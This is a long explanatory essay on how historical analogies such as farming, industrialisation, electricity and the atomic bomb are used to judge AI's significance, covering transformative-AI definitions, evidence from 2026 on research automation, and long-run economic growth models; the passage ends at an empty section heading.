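# Historical Analogies for the Importance of AI: The Agricultural Revolution, the Industrial Revolution and the Atomic Bomb

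## What a historical comparison claims about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field, and now the industry, that builds computer systems to do work that used to require human thought. People trying to say how much AI matters often compare it with an earlier turning point. This kind of comparison is a historical analogy, which uses a known past event to make a claim about a less known present or future one. The past event is called the source case, and what the speaker wants to explain, in this case AI, is called the target.

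People most often compare AI to three historical developments. The agricultural revolution was the shift from foraging to farming, which began about 12,000 years ago and took millennia to spread. The Industrial Revolution was the shift to machine production and fossil energy that began in Britain in the eighteenth century, and people often include the later arrival of electricity in it. The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War and first tested it in 1945, seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that gives the bomb its energy.

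Someone who compares AI to electricity expects a very different future from someone who compares it to the atomic bomb, though both may be thinking of the same software. The difference comes from how people reason from a historical case to a conclusion about AI.

### From source case to conclusion

The best-known account of that reasoning is structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). The paper begins with the sentence "an electric battery is like a reservoir". The comparison works because both store energy and release it to drive something else. They look very different and a reservoir is much bigger, but neither difference weakens the comparison.

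The theory therefore separates attributes from relations. An attribute describes one object, as in LARGE(x). A relation links two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). A higher-order relation links whole statements, as in CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)]. A listener pairs the objects of the source case (Gentner calls it the base) with objects in the target, b₁ with t₁ and b₂ with t₂, and then follows three rules:

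- Drop the attributes. That A(b₁) is true gives no reason to expect A(t₁).
- Keep the relations. R(b₁, b₂) becomes R(t₁, t₂).
- Where there are many relations to choose from, prefer those that a higher-order relation, such as a cause, ties into a system. This is the systematicity principle.

When the atom is compared with the solar system, a listener carries over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets, but not that it is hotter. Mass, distance and attraction form a system in which a change in one forces a change in the others, and temperature is not part of it. Gentner's early evidence for this was modest. People wrote down what they took comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" to mean, and judges sorted the answers into attributes and relations. Relations predominated, and people rated as most apt the comparisons for which they had written the most relational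 material. Gentner and Smith (2013) write in *Analogical Learning and Reasoning* that later theories have largely converged on the same assumptions. Gentner is hardly a neutral judge of that, but the main early rival theory, which centred on the reasoner's goals, also holds that people map one case onto another.

For AI, the important step comes after the parts of the two cases have been matched. If the source case has a further fact connected to the shared structure, and the corresponding fact about the target is missing, the listener assumes that it holds there too. This is a projected inference, a conclusion carried over from the source to the target without separate evidence. It may be right, but analogy is a form of induction, as Gentner (2025) points out in *Analogy*, so its conclusions are not guaranteed to be true.

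Choosing a source case does not settle the mapping either, because the same case can support more than one internally consistent mapping. Gentner and Smith describe an experiment by Barbara Spellman and Keith Holyoak, who asked people to compare the 1991 Gulf War with the Second World War, with Saddam Hussein as Hitler. Some participants cast President George Bush as Franklin Roosevelt and matched the United States of 1991 with the United States of the 1940s. Others cast Bush as Winston Churchill, and nearly all of them matched the United States with Britain.

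### Electricity and the bomb, part by part

In 2017 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, told a Stanford business audience that AI was the new electricity. He said that electricity had transformed almost everything a century earlier, and that he had "a hard time thinking of an industry" that AI would not transform within several years (Lynch, 2017).

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) granted that the electricity comparison captures AI's generality, but objected that it fails to bring out the danger to national security. They preferred to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, and drew most of their parallels from nuclear technology. The table sets the two comparisons side by side. The nuclear column follows their paper closely. Ng gave only an outline of the electricity comparison, and the rest of that column is what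 a listener would plausibly fill in.

| Part | "AI is the new electricity" | "AI is like nuclear weapons" |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | Electric power → AI software | The bomb → superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields |
| What it depends on | Power stations and wiring → data and skilled staff | Uranium → AI chips |
| Who builds it | Power companies → AI companies | The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme → the AI companies' largest projects |
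| Who acts on it | Firms in every industry → the same | Rival states → the same |
| What causes what | A general input leads each industry to reorganise | A decisive weapon leads states to race, then to restrain each other by threats |
| What the listener drops | Voltage, copper, electric shocks | Blast, fallout, radioactivity |

People who accept the comparison with electricity will expect AI to be used in every trade, to spread from firm to firm as people learn to use it, to make most things cheaper, and to put some people out of work. They will not expect a catastrophe; Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People who accept the comparison with nuclear weapons will expect a few powerful owners, secrecy, a race between governments, a moment when the balance of power shifts, and a real chance of mass death. They will naturally think of treaties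 and inspectors rather than retraining schemes.

The bottom row of the table illustrates Gentner's first rule. AI is not radioactive, but nobody thinks this refutes the comparison. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, says explicitly that the two technologies resemble each other in their consequences, not their physics. The serious objections concern relations. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) held that AI is closer to enabling technologies such as the combustion engine or electricity than to any specific weapon. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and reports that critics of nuclear-inspired policy make the same point. They see nuclear weapons as one narrow class of military hardware and AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that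 keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. If they are right, the entry for "who acts on it" is wrong, and the inferences that depend on it are unsupported.

An attribute that a listener can safely ignore for one conclusion may matter for another. Radioactivity is as irrelevant as the colour of the sun to the question of how dangerous AI is, but it matters to someone designing an inspection regime because it affects what inspectors can detect. Hatz reports the observation that AI chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

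### Size, course and remedy

A historical comparison can include three separate claims about AI. The first is about how large the change will be. The second is about how fast and in what order it will happen, and who will gain or lose along the way. The third is about what people should do about it.

We can infer little about how a change will unfold from its size. Farming and the atomic bomb both count as enormous changes, but farming took millennia to spread, while the bomb went from a laboratory finding to a working weapon in seven years. Someone who becomes convinced that AI is a change of similar size has therefore learned nothing about its speed. The term "transformative AI" means AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition specifies the size of the transition but not its course.

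Expecting AI to follow the course of nuclear technology does not, in turn, settle what to do about it. Hatz records that people who make the comparison have called both for a government-led effort like the Manhattan Project, to win a race, and for an international overseer to police one, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. People also disagreed in the early nuclear years. Some proposed handing the technology to an international organisation, while Bertrand Russell, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

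Speakers often give evidence for one claim and win agreement to all three. Ng's evidence, in Lynch's report, was that AI already powered web search and advertising and decided whether people got bank loans. That breadth supports the claim about size, but it does not show that the change will be gradual or safe, though the word "electricity" suggests both. Ng argued separately against the fear of evil machines, on the grounds that AI was still very limited and that there was no clear path to a sentient one. Ng's remedy, paying unemployed people to study, relied on a different precedent, agriculture, where automation had led the United States to overhaul its schools and universities.

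Hendrycks and colleagues move faster from the size of the stakes to a remedy. "Given the stakes," they write, "superintelligence is inescapably a matter of national security", and an effective strategy should therefore draw on the history of national security policy. But high stakes alone do not show that security policy is the right response. Climate change has high stakes too, and few governments have put their militaries in charge of it. Hendrycks and colleagues do support part of their programme with a separate argument. They argue that a state could sabotage a rival's AI project fairly easily, by cyberattack or by striking data centres, and that this mutual exposure could deter any state from a bid for dominance. That argument depends on facts about data centres, not on the history of the atomic bomb.

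Listeners easily slide from one claim to the next because they complete patterns instead of checking each part. In one experiment that Gentner and Smith describe, readers even misremembered inferences they had drawn from an analogy as statements they had read. Makrehchi resists this slide by accepting the nuclear comparison for the scale of the danger but questioning one of the usual remedies, observing that AI spreads far more quickly than fission did and that treaties like those used for arms control may be too slow for it.

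Some uses of a comparison don't require AI to resemble the bomb closely. In the literature that Hatz reviewed, scholars also drew on nuclear history for vocabulary, such as that of deterrence theory, for warnings about policies that failed, and for proof that governments had once taken very bold proposals seriously. Differences can even make the warnings more useful, because learning why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI teaches us something about AI. These uses are a fair reason to study the bomb, but they don't justify telling an audience to expect a particular future because something similar happened before.

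### Fifty-five analogies for AI

Historical comparisons are one of many kinds of analogy for AI. In 2023 the researcher Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies in *AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, and sorted them under five themes. The first theme, essence, covers what AI is, such as a brain, a black box or an alien. Operation covers how it works, as when critics call a chatbot "autocomplete on steroids". Relation covers how people see themselves in relation to AI, for example as owners of a tool, keepers of an animal or parents of "mind children". Function covers what people use AI for, and impact covers its unintended risks, benefits and side effects.

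Maas finds that such descriptions have influence at five stages of policymaking:

- **Invention.** Engineers and investors back what they can picture. Talk of the electric car as a "computer on wheels" reportedly helped to keep engineers interested during a downturn in the early 2000s.
- **Research on effects.** The description of a technology helps to decide which disciplines study it and with what methods.
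- **The regulatory agenda.** Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines got a hearing by stressing the injuries. Campaigners against "killer robots" have had less success.
- **The framing of policy.** Officials who think of AI systems as products turn to product safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development.
- **Legislation and the courts.** If American judges treat a chatbot as a kind of search engine, its maker may enjoy some of the legal protection that online platforms have for other people's content. If they treat it as an author of content, the maker may be liable for what it produces.

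The evidence behind this list is uneven. Much of it consists of cases from older technologies in which the language and the policy changed together, and it is hard to tell which influenced the other. Maas does not overstate this evidence, and cites an experiment in which a change of metaphor shrank the majority for one policy without overturning it. Maas's survey also does not count how often people use each analogy. A newer catalogue by Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, aims to provide a standard vocabulary for political metaphor. It derives 49 frames from 685 metaphors in a linguistic database, checked against 82 earlier studies. A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some features and remedies stand out over others. Stone's example is the AI "race", which draws attention to speed and away from safety. Nobody had yet traced how metaphors for AI changed after the 1950s, according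 to Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent studies, so there is rather little evidence for claims about which comparison is becoming more common.

Only a handful of the 55 entries refer to past turning points, and they are not grouped together. Under function, nuclear weapons are the model for AI as a "critical strategic asset", while electricity, fire and the internal combustion engine are the models for AI as a "generally enabling technology". The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* opens with nuclear weapons and electricity as rival answers to the question of what AI is. The Industrial Revolution appears under both function and impact. The function entry describes AI as a "fourth industrial revolution", a change in the economy's industrial base. The impact entry describes it as a "revolutionary technology" whose effects may be on a par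 with those of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

For most entries, Maas notes what the analogy brings to a policymaker's attention: geopolitics, state races and proliferation for nuclear weapons, and inequality and the value of capital relative to labour for electricity. An official could start work on any of these. For "revolutionary technology", Maas notes only the size of the effect, which doesn't indicate who should do what.

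Maas also holds that an analogy cannot, in some sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right for "black box" or "mind children", but it is too lenient for a comparison with history. Listeners draw predictions from such a comparison, and those predictions can be false whatever the speaker's purpose. For example, AI may turn out to be larger or smaller than the Industrial Revolution, and faster or slower.

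## The agricultural and industrial revolutions as a measure of size

To judge whether AI is larger or smaller than the Industrial Revolution, researchers need to establish how large the Industrial Revolution was and what would count as matching it. Much of this work came from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, whose staff wanted to know where to give money.

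### From a question about grants to a definition

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky judged a cause partly by how many people it affected and how deeply. He also liked to look at the most extreme outcomes, even unlikely ones, which in American policy meant reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For anything larger, he suggested asking what the most significant developments in history had been and whether a development in the field could compare. He expected the answer to be no for most causes but thought it might be yes for AI.

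He compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he believed had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. He thought both revolutions came largely from new technologies and ideas, which people had produced by applying their intelligence. He left the reader to infer that machines able to supply intelligence could produce more such technologies. In Gentner's theory, listeners carry over causal relations of this kind, so the comparison conveys more than the size of AI's effects.

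Karnofsky turned the comparison into the short definition of transformative AI, which asks only for a transition at least as large as one of these two. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a longer definition, which AI satisfies if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists need to do, without help, to develop some other technology, and that technology eventually gets wide credit as the main driver of a transition of this size.
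- AI systems could do, without help and for roughly what human workers cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the longer definition would quite likely meet the short one too, though neither strictly implies the other. The condition about jobs specifies a quantity, so an economist could at least try to measure it. The conditions about science and about surveillance and weapons are harder to use because both repeat the phrase they are meant to clarify, so someone still has to decide what counts as a transition of this size.

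Neither definition mentions human-like minds. Karnofsky wanted to leave aside whether a machine is conscious, as a funder who cares about consequences can. He also wanted a term less restrictive than "artificial general intelligence", a hypothetical machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it were useless at most other things. A system that could interpret huge amounts of surveillance data might also qualify as transformative, depending on what governments did with it. The broad definition also affected his forecast, because transformative AI is more likely if there are many ways to reach it and some don't require copying most of what the brain does.

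That forecast was a chance of at least 10% within 20 years, by 2036. Karnofsky called the figure moderately robust, but was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He based little of the forecast on history. He drew on a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that machines could do most human professions by 2024, but he suspected that respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends and relatively junior researchers. He did not expect outsiders to find this very convincing. In response to Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars, he accepted that some forms of advanced AI might be centuries away, but he had found no systematic argument for this.

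He cited the past revolutions in answer to a different objection, that such an extreme claim needs extreme proof. He said that two changes of this size had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300, and that each had arguably made another more likely. People have tried to make this last idea precise with models of long-run growth. This is a fair reply to someone who calls such a change impossible, but it gives no reason to choose a probability of 10% over 2%.

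### Measuring the yardstick

Karnofsky picked his two revolutions without measuring them. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser tried to measure one of them in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017). He listed aspects of human well-being, looked for data on each going back to 1000 BCE, and compared the years before 1760 with those after 1800. He ended up with six indicators.

| Indicator | How Muehlhauser built it | What it shows |
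|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth, for health | A slowly rising line between 25 and 30 years for the pre-industrial era, following historians' estimates | Movement of perhaps 5 years before industry; a gain of about 36 years by 2000 |
| Output (GDP) per person | Estimates by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, in 1990 international dollars | Around 90 to 200 until 1800, 679 in 1900, 6,539 in 2000 |
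| Share of people in extreme poverty | Data from 1820 on people living on less than a dollar a day; an assumed gentle slope before that | Nearly everyone for most of history, then a long fall |
| Energy captured per person per day | Estimates by the historian Ian Morris of food, fuel and raw materials, for the leading regions of West and East | A very slow rise until just after 1800, then a steep one |
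| War-making capacity, for technological power | Morris's score for the same regions, which combines numbers of fighters, weapons, speed and supply | 250 points for the West in 2000; less than 0.2 for anyone before 1600 |
| Share of people living in a democracy | A dataset of political regimes that starts in 1800; zero assumed for earlier years | 0.69% in 1800, then a steep rise |

All six lines stay almost flat for 2,800 years and bend sharply upward shortly after 1800. Muehlhauser marked other famous events on the chart and found nothing comparable. By his estimates, the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population and Genghis Khan's conquests about 9.5%, yet neither had a lasting effect even on population size. The Second World War, which killed about 2.9%, is a small kink in a rising population curve. The Scientific Revolution of the seventeenth century gave Europe a new physics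 but did not change these measures nearly as much as they changed after 1800. To show how much major developments can differ in their effects, Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to American life expectancy.

Some of the flatness comes from how he drew the lines. For life expectancy, poverty and democracy, he filled in the early centuries from historians' general impressions, and he says that true data on life expectancy would show downward spikes for catastrophes such as the Black Death. Output per person, for which he had more estimates, did go up and down before 1800. The finding about size still holds, because smoothing could hide a bad century but not a doubling of the human lifespan, and no plausible correction to DeLong's figures would remove a rise to more than thirty times the pre-industrial level.

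The choice of indicators is a more serious weakness. Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or social life, and gave up an attempt to chart slavery, which he thought might have been the best measure of political freedom. He used war-making capacity as a proxy for technology in general, reasoning that a society able to fly bombs across the world can also fly passengers and goods there. That is probably true, but it means that the hydrogen bomb raises the score on a chart of human well-being. He also assumed that the Industrial Revolution caused the change that followed it, though he called this assumption "quite plausibly wrong". He left out the agricultural revolution almost entirely because it predates written records and the data are so poor, which leaves half of Karnofsky's yardstick without measurements.

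### Why readers heard something smaller

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) wrote that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. He blamed this partly on talk of a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase people usually use for a much smaller change. The numbering implies a second and a third industrial revolution, usually electricity with mass production and then computers, and on his chart neither looks anything like the first. Someone who hears "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" and pictures the arrival of office computers will therefore badly underestimate the change. Muehlhauser was reporting his organisation's experience, not a survey, but the confusion is plausible because Maas's catalogue has separate entries with very similar names for the "fourth industrial revolution" and AI as a "revolutionary technology".

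According to the same note, Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact to arrive by 2036, only a decent chance that it would be more or less locked in by then. This is reasonable given the history of the Industrial Revolution. Historians usually date it in Britain to about 1760 to 1830, but the largest gains in health and income took many decades more. An observer in London in 1800 with perfect statistics would have seen little of what Muehlhauser's chart shows. Similarly, transformative AI could already exist in a year when the world's economic figures look ordinary, so the forecast is harder to check than its single date suggests.

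In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four definitions and found some of them circular. One defined transformative AI as AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which leaves open what counts as radical. Karnofsky's definition avoids this circularity by referring to actual events. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone still found it unclear what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause change "comparable to the industrial revolution", or how AI would bring it about. The Industrial Revolution changed incomes, lifespans, cities, work and war, and a new technology might match it in some of these but not others.

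Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed describing transformative changes along three dimensions. Generality is how many areas of life a change affects, fundamentality is how deeply it changes the basic ways people live and work, and extremity is how large it is over a short time. Nuclear weapons changed the relations between great powers suddenly and fundamentally, but they affected far fewer areas of life than electricity or steam did. Farming and industry score very high on all three dimensions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also hold that people cannot easily undo any transformative change. For example, governments can't unlearn how to build a nuclear weapon, and typists still use a keyboard layout patented in 1878.

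Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone derived two levels from this. "Transformative AI" would change society about as much as a single general-purpose technology such as electricity, the internal combustion engine or nuclear power. "Radically transformative AI" would change it as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky had already used "transformative AI" for the larger change, so readers have to check which sense a writer intends.

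The split is still useful because it puts nuclear technology and farming on different levels, while looser talk of "turning points" puts them side by side. Farming began with the domestication of plants and industry with steam power, so in both cases a lower-level technology came first and the larger change grew out of it. This raises the question of why steam led to so much more than electricity, which was just as general, and nobody has a settled explanation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect AI to pass through the lower level too and consider a sudden jump to the higher one very unlikely, but two past cases are weak evidence for that. They also concede that nobody can say beforehand which AI systems belong to which level, because the levels depend on results.

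### Karnofsky's conditions in late 2026

Ten years into Karnofsky's twenty-year window, there is a good deal of evidence on the condition about science, mostly from companies measuring how much of their own research AI does. The condition concerns the development of technologies other than AI, but AI research requires many of the same abilities. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the output of agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps.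 Humans had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful attempts at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed two months later (November 2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers had changed which tasks they handed over, so some of the gain may come from better choices about what to delegate. Agents' abilities are uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI's own researchers complained about the agents'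 judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

AI has not yet met this condition because it requires performing every necessary function of a scientist without help. Karnofsky included the requirement to work unaided to distinguish transformative AI from the systems of 2016. Much of what AI still lacks is the ability to choose what to study, judge what a result is worth, and finish long jobs alone.

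People disagree about how fast that distance is closing. The Rundown AI also reports that at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, the model Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the speed-up, but had no controlled experiment to confirm this. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

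On the other side, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used benchmark results and records of real work to estimate the length of task that AI can complete four times out of five. The length extrapolated from benchmarks was 33 times the length estimated from work inside OpenAI and 41 times that from work inside Google, and Naam found that the gap was growing. Benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers, so one would expect this if AI is improving quickly at those tasks and more slowly at the messier parts of research, and the condition about science requires progress on both.

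The condition about jobs looks further off. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and warns that it may not extend to other work. A large share of the world's full-time jobs involve growing food, building, cooking, cleaning or looking after people, and success at writing code is weak evidence that AI can do any of these. Agents can also be expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices in October, up from more than $600 in mid-August. That is $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, far more than most people earn, though simpler jobs would presumably need much less computing. Karnofsky's alternative test, half of the world's wages, may be easier to meet than half of its jobs, because office work in rich countries accounts for a larger share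 of pay than of workers.

Tests of AI systems cannot show whether the condition about surveillance and weapons is met. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that mass surveillance was already technically possible in 2019, given enough money, and that whether it happens depends more on politics than on technology. AI in policing or war has not yet led to a transition on the scale of those in Muehlhauser's chart. But we cannot rule out that the technology behind one is already in use, just as the London statistician of 1800 could not have ruled out the Industrial Revolution.

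### What size leaves open

Even if AI meets one of these conditions, how fast the change will come is an open question. Of the schemes described here, only Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's includes speed, as part of extremity, and even they list several possible routes to the higher level, from a sudden shift to an incremental one.

A change can qualify as transformative without being good. Karnofsky deliberately left risks and remedies out of his 2016 post, and his conditions for qualifying include autonomous weapons. Muehlhauser's chart can mislead on this point because every large change on it is a gain in what he set out to measure. He found no loss of similar size in recorded history, so he had no precedent for judging what would cause one. He guessed that he would start to worry seriously about a catastrophe that killed 15% of the world's population within three decades. He added that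 a worldwide authoritarian government might do comparable damage with far fewer deaths.

Most of Muehlhauser's indicators are averages for the whole world, and the others cover only its leading regions. He considered adding a measure of inequality but decided against it, partly because people compare themselves with their neighbours more than with foreigners, and partly because the global gap widened mainly through some countries escaping poverty rather than others becoming poorer. The averages still hide differences in when countries benefited. Life expectancy began to rise in the early industrial countries in the early nineteenth century, but it stayed low for much longer in China and India, which industrialised later.

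## Whether the history of growth points to a third transition

Some researchers think that history can help forecast growth as well as provide a standard of comparison. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster. If such accelerations follow a pattern, it might show how fast the next one will be and even when it will come.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) divided economic history into growth modes. A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant rate, so it doubles at regular intervals. Hanson took DeLong's estimates of world output and replaced those for the earliest periods with newer estimates, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so DeLong had inferred it from population estimates.

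Hanson then fitted combinations of exponential curves to these points, measuring errors in logarithms so that the huge outputs of the last century would not dominate the result. When he added the curves, he needed four, including one with a doubling time of 58 years that he found hard to interpret. He preferred to combine three curves with the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one. If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. If a is large, the economy switches abruptly to the bigger mode, and if a is close to 0, the two blend slowly. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson argues that the first change was more abrupt because farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

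| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | About 150 times, compared with the growth of animal brains |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 145 times |

Both combinations miss the data by less than 2% on average. But the world economy has never come close to doubling in 6.3 years. In Hanson's preferred model, the industrial mode is still taking over, and 6.3 years is the doubling time it will eventually reach. At the crossover in 2020, the formula gives growth equal to the average of the two modes' rates, or between 5 and 6% a year. Actual world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, as the economist David Roodman points out in an essay for Open Philanthropy, so it grew by less than 4% a year.

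### Working the extrapolation

Hanson presented the forecast to a wider audience in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004). The economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and has doubled about every 15 years under industry, which is 60 times faster. In Hanson's model, the doubling time is heading for about 6 years, which is 150 times faster than under farming. If the next transition brings the same speed-up as the last, the economy would then double about every three months (15 years divided by 60) or every two weeks (6 years divided by 150). Hanson's own range was 7 to 16 days because he used the shorter doubling time and speed-ups of up to 300.

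This calculation uses the industrial doubling time twice, first to work out the speed-up and then as the number divided by that speed-up. If the doubling time is T years, the next one is T²/900 years, so any error in T gets squared. Raising T from six years to 15, a factor of two and a half, raises the result from two weeks to three months, a factor of about six. The latest doubling took 19 years, which would give nearly five months.

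The forecast also changed between versions of the paper. When Hanson announced the first version in June 1998, in a note called *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a doubling time "between one month and four years". In the May 2000 revision he wrote "weeks, not years", and his preferred model gives 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which past speed-up is repeated. In the abstract of a later revision he wrote "days, not years", but added that the evidence only "weakly suggests" this. The last two forecasts are close, since two weeks is 14 days. However, the four-curve model in the May 2000 revision gives anything from about 18 days to 4 years, so a forecast in weeks depends on preferring one of two models that fit the data almost equally well.

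Hanson's dates for the next transition are less reliable than his estimates of growth speed. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of world output as an earlier mode did, his preferred model puts the next transition in 1976, 1996 or 2072. Another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson tested both models on data up to 1900. The four-curve model forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model forecast only 22-fold growth because it dated industry's takeover to 2060. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction because most people who hear it will die before anyone can check it.

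Hanson also gave an economic reason why a third transition might happen. In the 2004 essay he argued that most inventions, including steam engines and electricity, were part of a growth mode and did not change the growth rate. A substitute for human labour might change it, because labour receives about 70% of world income and the supply of people grows slowly. Machines that could do almost everything people do would multiply as fast as the economy needed them. Hanson wrote that in simple models of this kind, the economy could double in a month or a week. But a model he worked out in detail, which the same reader quotes, gives growth of 45% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. That is ten times faster than the model's growth without such machines, but about 40 times slower than a doubling every two weeks. Hal Finney, who forwarded the essay to a mailing list, asked how it fitted with another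 of Hanson's essays, which concluded that the world economy absorbs even very broad technologies slowly.

### Growth that never stops accelerating

The main rival to Hanson's model has no separate modes. It assumes that growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets larger. If Y is output and t is time, then:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is positive, a larger economy grows faster, and output reaches infinity on a finite date. The date follows in three steps:

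1. Put the terms in Y on one side: Y^−(1+b) dY = a dt.
2. Integrate from today, when t = 0 and output is Y₀: Y₀^−b − Y^−b = abt.
3. As Y grows without limit, Y^−b shrinks to zero, which leaves t = 1/(abY₀^b).

Since aY₀^b is today's growth rate, the time left until Y becomes infinite is 1/(b × today's growth rate). This time is finite because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. Economists call this growth hyperbolic and the point where Y becomes infinite a singularity.

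In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of population figures and predicted, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and population growth has been slowing since 1968. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer extended the data to a million years and argued that growth accelerated because more people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Hanson had also tried a simple hyperbolic curve, but it missed his data by 10% on average and reached infinity in 2004.

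Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) gives the most careful version. Roodman added random shocks at every moment, so a plague or an early invention affects all later output. His preferred data series for world output runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He estimated b at 0.55, which means each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. The median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years. Most of the real figures fell near the middle of the range the fitted model produced.

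Roodman explains the acceleration with an example. An economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from two units to six. Tripling labour, capital and skills triples output, and tripling technology triples it again, to 36. The standard models of the 1950s don't produce this runaway growth because technology in them improves at a fixed rate, however much the economy invests in it.

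Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, and he lists several faults in his own model. When he fitted it only to data from before 1820, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high, and those since 1990 surprisingly low. If the model were right, the errors would not cluster like this. By the formula above, the economy would have had to be growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019 for output to become infinite in 2047. At the actual rate of the previous two decades, the date moves to about 2068, and a further slowdown would delay it more.

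The model also leaves out the time ideas take to spread, the limits of energy and natural resources, and people's ability to change course. When Roodman added a natural resource that production uses up, simulated output shot upwards and then collapsed to nothing. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could explode or implode. He considers AI the most plausible cause of an explosion.

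### The dispute over the ancient data

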